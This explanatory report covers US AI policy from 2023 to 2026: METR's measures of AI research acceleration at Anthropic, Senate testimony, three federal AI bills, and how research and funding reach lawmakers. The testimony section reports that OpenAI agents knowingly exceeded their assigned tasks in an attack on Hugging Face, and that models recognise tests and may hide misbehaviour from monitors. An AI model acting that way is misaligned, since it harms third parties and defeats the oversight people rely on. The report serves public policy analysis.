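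How much evidence lawmakers should require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a duty to report test results proves unnecessary, developers will have wasted some staff time and the legislature can repeal it. Banning a model that helps design vaccines could lead to deaths if the ban is a mistake, so a ban needs much stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, an estimate as uncertain as Righetti's can be enough to justify a cheap safeguard, such as having suppliers of synthetic DNA check who is ordering dangerous sequences.

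## 2026: research on automated AI development and the federal bills

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading developers, and lawmakers had begun to ask what would happen if it took over the rest of the research. The companies hold much of the evidence. Outsiders can test models that are on sale, but not those that developers keep to themselves and use to build the next ones.

### How AI could speed up AI research

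Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the process into three stages:

1. A more capable model does more research work, and does it better.
2. The extra work adds to the total research effort, unless something else is in short supply.
3. The extra effort produces a more capable model, and the process starts again.

The second stage is the most disputed. Suppose a company doubles its research staff by adding AI workers but buys no more chips. Progress might nearly double if its people had been short of time to write and check code. But if they had been waiting for chips to run experiments, the new workers would mostly have to wait too. People who expect all three stages to hold up call the result recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

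### METR's measure of task length

METR's best-known measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and finds the task length at which each model's success rate falls to 50 per cent.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Those two figures alone imply slightly slower growth, with a doubling about every 4.2 months, but the tasks changed in between. At the reported rate, time horizons would grow by almost 80 per cent in the three months between the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires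 by default.

These results come mainly from tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. Choosing a research direction is closer to these open-ended tasks than to fixing a bug, so the doubling rate may be of little use for predicting when AI could run a whole research programme.

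The time-horizon trend also has a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look less impressive, but it affects the recent part less because difficulty does rise with length in that range.

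### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

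The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with earlier growth. The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
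| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Highest staff guess in informal polls | 12 times |

METR gave the polls little weight because the staff had not thought hard about their answers. The figure of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

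METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If a model used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, AI would be responsible for roughly 8 of the extra 10. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet carried out major training work independently. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for the speed-up, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

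Davidson concluded from these findings that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought. He changed his mind less about an intelligence explosion. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of chips doesn't prevent all gains from extra labour, but the shortage could still limit them later.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR wrote in the report that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them.

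Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since a public account of how to double the pace of AI research might spread the problem it describes. But the redactions leave outside researchers little to examine beyond the benchmark analysis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Forecasts of what happens next depend heavily on that analysis, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check it.

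In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions can be true, but a reader of the public one would have thought the company was further from the twofold threshold.

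The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the redacted material. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

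METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in a May review of the company's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew too much from a small staff survey. Outside review therefore seems to have given the public information it would not otherwise have had. The review happened because Anthropic agreed to it, and no US law requires other developers to allow outside review.

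### The question reaches the Senate

On 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 scenario, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) he estimated a chance of about 50 per cent that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He said human staff would then resemble the board of a company whose employees were all AI systems, and would rely on those systems to explain what was happening.

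He said misbehaviour would become harder to detect because models increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence. His main example was the attack on Hugging Face that July, in which OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their assigned tasks. The agents had received some alignment training and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

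Kokotajlo recommended far more transparency, and complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, over six days on site. He also recommended that companies move computing power out of AI research. By the estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their compute on it. Cutting that to 10 per cent would leave research with a fifth of its computing power and free 40 per cent of the total for customers and safety work. Progress might slow less than fivefold, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. But the cut would reduce the supply of labour as well as the number of experiments, because AI systems that do research also run on chips.

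Other hearings that autumn covered different matters. In early December, members of both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China, which he said he had not known about. Mowshowitz supports subpoenaing Anthropic for the full METR report as a more direct way for Congress to learn about automated research. A committee could read the report in private without giving competitors the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

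### Voluntary testing and the December deadline

The White House has so far relied on developers' cooperation. President Trump's June 2026 order invites them to submit models for classified government testing. Classification keeps dangerous results from spreading, but it also prevents outside researchers from learning from the tests or checking them. Testing shortly before release is also late for a model that is already doing research inside the company.

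On 29 September, the day before Kokotajlo testified, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to the deadline, and minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies must therefore choose auditors before the standards that the auditors will check are set.

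Researchers at GovAI and elsewhere had already worked through many of the practical problems. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues examined reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. They expected such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. Reviews could also leak sensitive information, add expense and damage a company's reputation, but they thought companies could reduce these problems by borrowing methods from other industries. They posed six questions about any review: who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer judges compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect the company's decisions, and when it happens.

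Those questions are a good test of the accord. The December deadline determines when companies must hire an auditor, but not whether the auditor sees unreleased models or whether a bad finding delays a release. METR's work at Anthropic shows why these details matter. METR had unusually good access to data, but it could not freely examine internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic controlled what it could publish.

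A compliance review is also limited because a company can comply fully with a weak framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and his colleagues proposed a broader audit, in which auditors would check companies' safety claims and also judge their practices against outside standards. They described several levels of assurance, from an inspection over a fixed period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor for any of these levels by the end of December.

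### Private regulators under public supervision

Two of the three main federal bills would give much of the testing to *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess AI companies under government supervision. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed an early version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

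In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government sets target results, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they know how to achieve those results. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would bring in technical skill that governments struggle to hire.

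The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky securities paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments supervise the private regulators, but this works only if officials can recognise a bad result. That is hard for catastrophic risks, because the companies under a careless regulator may go years without an accident.

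Before the idea reached Congress, it appeared in a 2025 California bill, SB 813. The bill proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for developers that earned a certificate. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported the bill, promotes the approach under the same name as the federal proposals. Hadfield and Clark are therefore a plausible source for the federal bills, but finance has used outside auditors for much longer, and a shared design does not show who borrowed from whom.

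Clark has a closer personal link to a fourth text, a draft bill that Anthropic, which he co-founded, had been showing to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they assessed, provided it did not depend on the results. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The payment rule would stop bribes, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

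### From preemption to three stronger bills

In June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a weaker draft proposal, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would preempt state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

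On 16 September a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the research group FAR.AI wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further. By early December all three leading bills included terms that would leave stronger state laws in place. The letter may have contributed to this, as may the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections and the Hugging Face attack. Representative Sara Jacobs alluded to the attack when she announced the SAFE AI Act with Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

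The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff placed inside the companies |
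| Power over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| New liability rules | None reported | None reported | Developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | CAISI may impose them |

The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it lacks a central part of Hadfield and Clark's design, in which private regulators must achieve results that the government sets. Without such standards, two evaluators could both do their job properly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

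The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not intend the attack, and Hugging Face was not its customer. If a developer had to pay for such damage without the victim having to prove negligence, it would have a reason to supervise its agents even where no regulator was watching. Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes, since a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

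SAFE also deals most directly with automated research. It covers models before internal use as well as before release, and it would let CAISI require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, which would allow something like the shift in computing power that Kokotajlo had proposed two months earlier. This similarity doesn't show that the drafters got the idea from him. By then, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for some way of controlling the pace of frontier AI development. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice from experts, but did not name any.

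None of the three bills is law, and only SAFE has a Republican sponsor. MONITOR would turn the voluntary testing under the June order into a compulsory licence. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, but the order rules out licensing.

### What could happen in 18 months

The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. METR's doubling rate gives a rough idea of what that delay could mean:

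18 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling = 5 doublings

2^5 = 32

If the trend held, time horizons would be 32 times longer when the rules began than when Congress passed them. A 27-hour horizon would grow to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. The increase would be about 20-fold if horizons doubled every 4.2 months, and eightfold if they doubled every six months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives reasons to doubt such extrapolations by comparing them with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs on the companies' own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's trend implied task lengths 33 times longer than those OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, which would put performance on real work roughly 18 months behind the benchmark. If the gap stayed constant, practical ability would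 still grow 32-fold over those 18 months, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the increase smaller.

OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. A regulator that designed its tests when Congress passed a bill would probably need new ones by the time it could use them.

### Objections to licensing

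Critics have argued since 2023 that licences protect companies that already have them. Automated research raises a separate problem, because a company that needs approval only to release a model, as under MONITOR, could keep its best system private and use it to build a better one. Supporters of licensing can answer that approval should also cover internal use, as SAFE's tests do, but officials would then have to follow work that changes every day.

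An administration could also abuse a power to block models, by delaying a company it disliked or demanding political favours for approval. Narrow legal grounds and quick access to the courts would reduce that risk. Anthropic's draft sets very narrow grounds, allowing the government to block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Shakeel Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had been advocating since June. The main weakness is the word "imminent", because officials would have to show that harm was close when their best evidence might be an ambiguous test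 result.

Every version would be hard to staff. Government evaluators working inside several companies would need skills for which those companies pay far more than the government does. Independent verification organisations could pay better, which is the strongest practical argument for FRONTIER and MONITOR. Officials would still need enough expertise to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

### Objections to limits on growth

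A limit on how fast capabilities grow needs a measure that companies and regulators accept. If CAISI told Anthropic not to improve its models at more than 1.5 times the earlier rate, the company would be over the limit by METR's main estimate (1.9) but under it by METR's estimate including other developers' models (1.4). Anthropic would then have strong reason to challenge the method in court.

Limits on inputs are easier to enforce, since an inspector can count chips and check how a company uses them. Their weakness is that better algorithms have recently improved models more than extra compute has. Kokotajlo's proposal partly avoids this by restricting the compute used to search for better algorithms, as well as for final training runs. Companies would still argue over which work counts as AI research. For instance, an experiment that makes a model more reliable may make it both safer and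 more capable.

Opponents also warn that American limits would help China, whose best open-weight models are only months behind. If Chinese developers rely partly on copying American advances, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. Export controls also restrict the chips they could use to overtake. But a long American pause would eventually give up the lead, so a limit makes more sense as a way to gain time for a particular task, such as building reliable tests, than as a permanent restriction.

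Another worry is that slower AI progress would slow progress in medicine and other fields. Kokotajlo replies that companies could use the freed chips to serve more customers at lower prices. This would spread the benefits of existing models but would not replace discoveries that only a more capable model could make.

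## 2023 to 2026: press coverage, funding and the measurement of influence

The three leading federal AI bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. Eighteen months earlier, Congress nearly suspended state AI laws for ten years. The dispute over that suspension shows how research reaches officials through the press, because researchers, reporters and senators argued over the same obscure budget rule within a few weeks and left a dated public record.

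### The moratorium and the Byrd Rule

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies what the policy analyst Adam Thierer, quoted by Reason (2025), called "a parochial patchwork of rules". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress he favoured "giving the country time", as Fortune (2025) reported. Opponents objected that Congress was removing state protections without enacting federal ones.

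A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas 41 senators can block an ordinary bill. Under the Byrd Rule, each provision of a budget bill must change federal spending or revenue, and the change must not be "merely incidental" to another purpose. A provision that changes neither can stay only if it is a necessary condition of one that does. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule.

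The House had attached its moratorium to $500 million for the Commerce Department's own computer systems. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argued that nobody could seriously call a ban on state AI laws a necessary condition of that purchase. He pointed out that in 2021 the parliamentarian had advised against including a higher minimum wage and legal status for some immigrants in reconciliation bills, although both would have affected the budget far more directly.

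Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply to receive money from BEAD, a $42.45 billion broadband programme that the bill enlarged by $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). The parliamentarian cleared this version, then reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing. Cruz said that states would risk only the new $500 million. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that he was using 1.2 per cent of the programme to put conditions on all of it. On 27 June the parliamentarian allowed the provision on the condition that it plainly applied only to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves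 revised state AI pause* (2025).

Political opposition then defeated the moratorium. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with exemptions but abandoned it in less than a day, saying that the states had passed AI laws while Congress had not. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz voted with the majority and partly blamed "outside interests", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

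### What LawAI's memos contributed

LawAI wrote several analyses of the moratorium during those weeks. In its report for 2025, LawAI says that it briefed congressional staff, became the "go-to advisor" on the subject, and saw its memos "widely circulated and reported on in the media". The report links to press coverage, so readers can check the claim about the media, but the only evidence for the briefings is LawAI's own statement.

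One of the memos supports a more modest account. On 26 June, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) warned that the text would affect all $42.45 billion and added that the parliamentarian "may have already identified" this problem. She apparently had, since Cantwell said the same day that word of a rewrite had come the night before (Axios, *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). LawAI had published the same analysis a little earlier, so it may have helped. But Cantwell had made the argument publicly on 25 June, and she had her own committee staff.

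Arnold and Bullock also made the less familiar argument that private companies could use the moratorium in court. If California sued a chatbot company under a state AI law, for example, the company could ask the judge to dismiss the case, even if the federal government had no complaint about how California spent its broadband grant. They argued that a grant between two governments does not need to give outsiders this right, so this part of the text also broke the Byrd Rule. By their account, the text still had this problem on 30 June, hours before the vote.

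The memos show that a small institute can give reporters and staff usable legal analysis within days, but they are not evidence that LawAI changed the bill. The parliamentarian had conditionally cleared the moratorium under the Byrd Rule before the Senate rejected it, so the rule did not stop it.

The dispute continued after the vote. In November 2025 a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked, and LawAI's staff explained the draft's legal weaknesses to CNN, the *Financial Times* and NBC. President Trump signed an order in December anyway. John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that it did not "identify any legal authority" for overriding state laws, according to EPIC's *The Record* (2025). In March 2026 Blackburn released her own 291-page draft for a national framework. Its full name includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", according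 to the Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026).

### How AI 2027 reached the vice-president

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a story backed by forecasts. In it, an American company automates its own research, Chinese spies steal one of its models, and officials must decide whether to slow down. The story has two endings, one in which they race ahead and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which a slowdown gives people time to regain control.

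The *New York Times* covered the scenario when it came out, and its columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May. Later that month Vice-President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

Vance said on the record that he had read the forecast, which is better evidence than LawAI has for its briefings. Press coverage probably helped bring it to his attention. But he did not endorse it, and within weeks White House advisers were promoting a moratorium that would have blocked laws like SB 53. The Senate invited Kokotajlo in September 2026, which shows that legislators wanted to hear from him, but they might have invited a former OpenAI forecaster even if he had never written the forecast.

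A field experiment suggests that stories attract legislators' attention. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email 7,355 American state legislators, sending some a narrative about AI and others expert information. The narratives drew about as much engagement as the expert information. The researchers measured engagement by actions such as clicking on a link, which don't show whether a legislator's vote changed.

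### Politico's two investigations

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the funding went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits and places the fellows. Fortune (2023) reported that there were more than a dozen fellows. Critics feared they would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from existing harms.

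Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico that the network favoured licences because few companies outside it could meet the requirements. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, which had at first run the fellowship as a consultant until it could set up its own legal entity and pay salaries directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. A New American article very hostile to the network, *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, repeats both statements.

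That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Executive Order 14110, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting duties for developers. Cruz summarised the findings in a letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had already acknowledged that RAND helped with the order. A spokesperson said RAND had made initial recommendations on some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported that Jeffrey Hiday, also speaking for RAND, said it existed to research critical topics and share the results.

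Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before President Biden signed it. If RAND was already helping with the order, Alstott may have recommended measures that he knew the White House was considering, so the match may not show that his testimony influenced the order. Still, RAND's admission makes its role in the order better documented than any other research institute's.

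Cruz's letter is partisan and careless about funding and affiliations. He described $16 million in grants as funding for work on AI risk, but Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), drawing on Politico, lists $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also listed Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, although Matheny had left it nine months earlier. These errors do not affect the evidence about RAND's drafts.

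### Secondments

In a secondment, one organisation temporarily lends an employee to another. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and nonprofits.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used that law while working at the White House to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown centre Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The news site Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's effort to restrict chip exports. This adds to the evidence that people from CSET shaped the chip controls, although it does not show which parts Buchanan wrote.

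The Examiner stresses that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which later lobbied to keep chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also noted that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The Examiner accepts that these ties do not prove donors gave orders, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

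GovAI has seconded staff to Britain's technology department and the OECD. Secondments give governments scarce skills quickly. They also let the lending institute learn what officials need and whom to call, which gives it an advantage over critics who have nobody working inside government.

### Who pays for the research

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. About 60 per cent went on staff, including its fellows, and the rest was split roughly evenly between premises and other operating costs. GovAI names Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as its institutional funders. It also receives donations through two public giving websites.

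GovAI lists no AI company among its funders, but some of its money comes from people who have invested in one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested in that round. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest.

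Money can also pass through several organisations, so a think tank's immediate funder may not be the original donor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received its initial funding from another think tank, Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI governance, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

GovAI also trains people. It reports 81 seasonal fellows in 2025, chosen from about 18,000 applications, although the director gives the number as 74 in the introduction to the same report. About 60 per cent of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. This figure does not measure the fellowship's effect, because GovAI takes fewer than one applicant in 200 and many of those it picks might have found such jobs anyway. If, for example, 45 per cent of the closest runners-up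 also found such jobs, the fellowship would have raised a person's chances by only about 15 percentage points.

### Company money and lobbying

AI companies support governance research mostly by employing the researchers. They also spend money on lobbying, and the amount can be much larger than a research institute's budget.

| Spender and purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| GovAI, all activities, 2025 | $11.9 million |
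| Open Philanthropy, grants to RAND for AI and biosecurity, spring 2023 | $15.5 million |
| Meta, federal lobbying on all subjects, 2024 | About $24 million |
| Open Philanthropy, grants to CSET, 2019 to 2021 | $97 million |
| Leading the Future, election campaigns, at its launch in 2025 | More than $100 million |

These figures cover different periods and activities, so they show only the rough scale. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI rules. The industry therefore funds both sides of the debate as well as its own researchers.

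The companies' positions have also changed. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress in 2023 that AI needed regulation, but two years later he asked for "one federal approach focused on light touch". According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta. The Senate voted 99-1 to remove it from the bill.

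### What companies and universities study

Funding may matter more for which subjects researchers choose. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an AI model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 as safety or reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

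After adjusting for joint authorship, they found that 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with these subjects. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not just those on safety. Six company papers and 16 university papers covered behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and none dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. The companies concentrated on testing models and on training them to behave as intended.

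The search probably missed some papers. For example, a paper about diagnosing patients might contain none of its medical terms, which included "hospital" and "clinician". The sample also leaves out GovAI, CSET and other policy institutes. Still, the small difference between companies and universities suggests that commercial pressure is only part of the explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophical preoccupation with unlikely catastrophes and the lack of outside access to data on how people use AI products. They cannot tell from their counts how much each of these matters.

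### How often policy documents cite research

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, measured what share of research is cited in policy documents. They searched for 18,343,140 publications from 2010 to 2019 in the reference lists held by Overton, a database of documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks. Only 3.9 per cent had been cited at least once by June 2020.

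| Field | Share cited in a policy document |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 12.34% |
| Life and earth sciences | 5.96% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 5.72% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.93% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.62% |

*How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) used a different index of publications and found a similar overall figure, with policy citations for 4.98 per cent of papers.

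The method works poorly for frontier AI research. Fang and colleagues matched papers by DOI, a permanent identifier, and included only work in a large index of journals and conferences, but many of the papers that legislators have used on frontier AI were preprints or institute reports. Policy citations are also slow to appear. 6.47 per cent of the 2010 papers had one, compared with 0.78 per cent of the 2019 papers. Computer scientists often publish at conferences, and by Fang and colleagues' counts only about 0.4 per cent of conference papers had a policy citation.

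The results also depend on which documents Overton includes. In 2020 about 14.5 per cent of its documents cited a scientific publication. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) puts the share at 7.7 per cent and warns that some countries, sources and subjects are overrepresented. Because the database includes think tank publications, two think tanks that cite each other would appear to be influencing policy.

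A policy document may cite a paper without relying on it much. For *Sci2Pol*, a project that trains AI models to write policy briefs, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) started with 140,000 pairs of papers and policy documents that cited them. They kept only documents that cited no more than three papers and that an AI model judged to be centred on the cited one, which left 639 pairs, or about 0.5 per cent. They chose these criteria to find good training examples rather than to estimate influence, but the result shows that a single paper is seldom a policy document's main subject.

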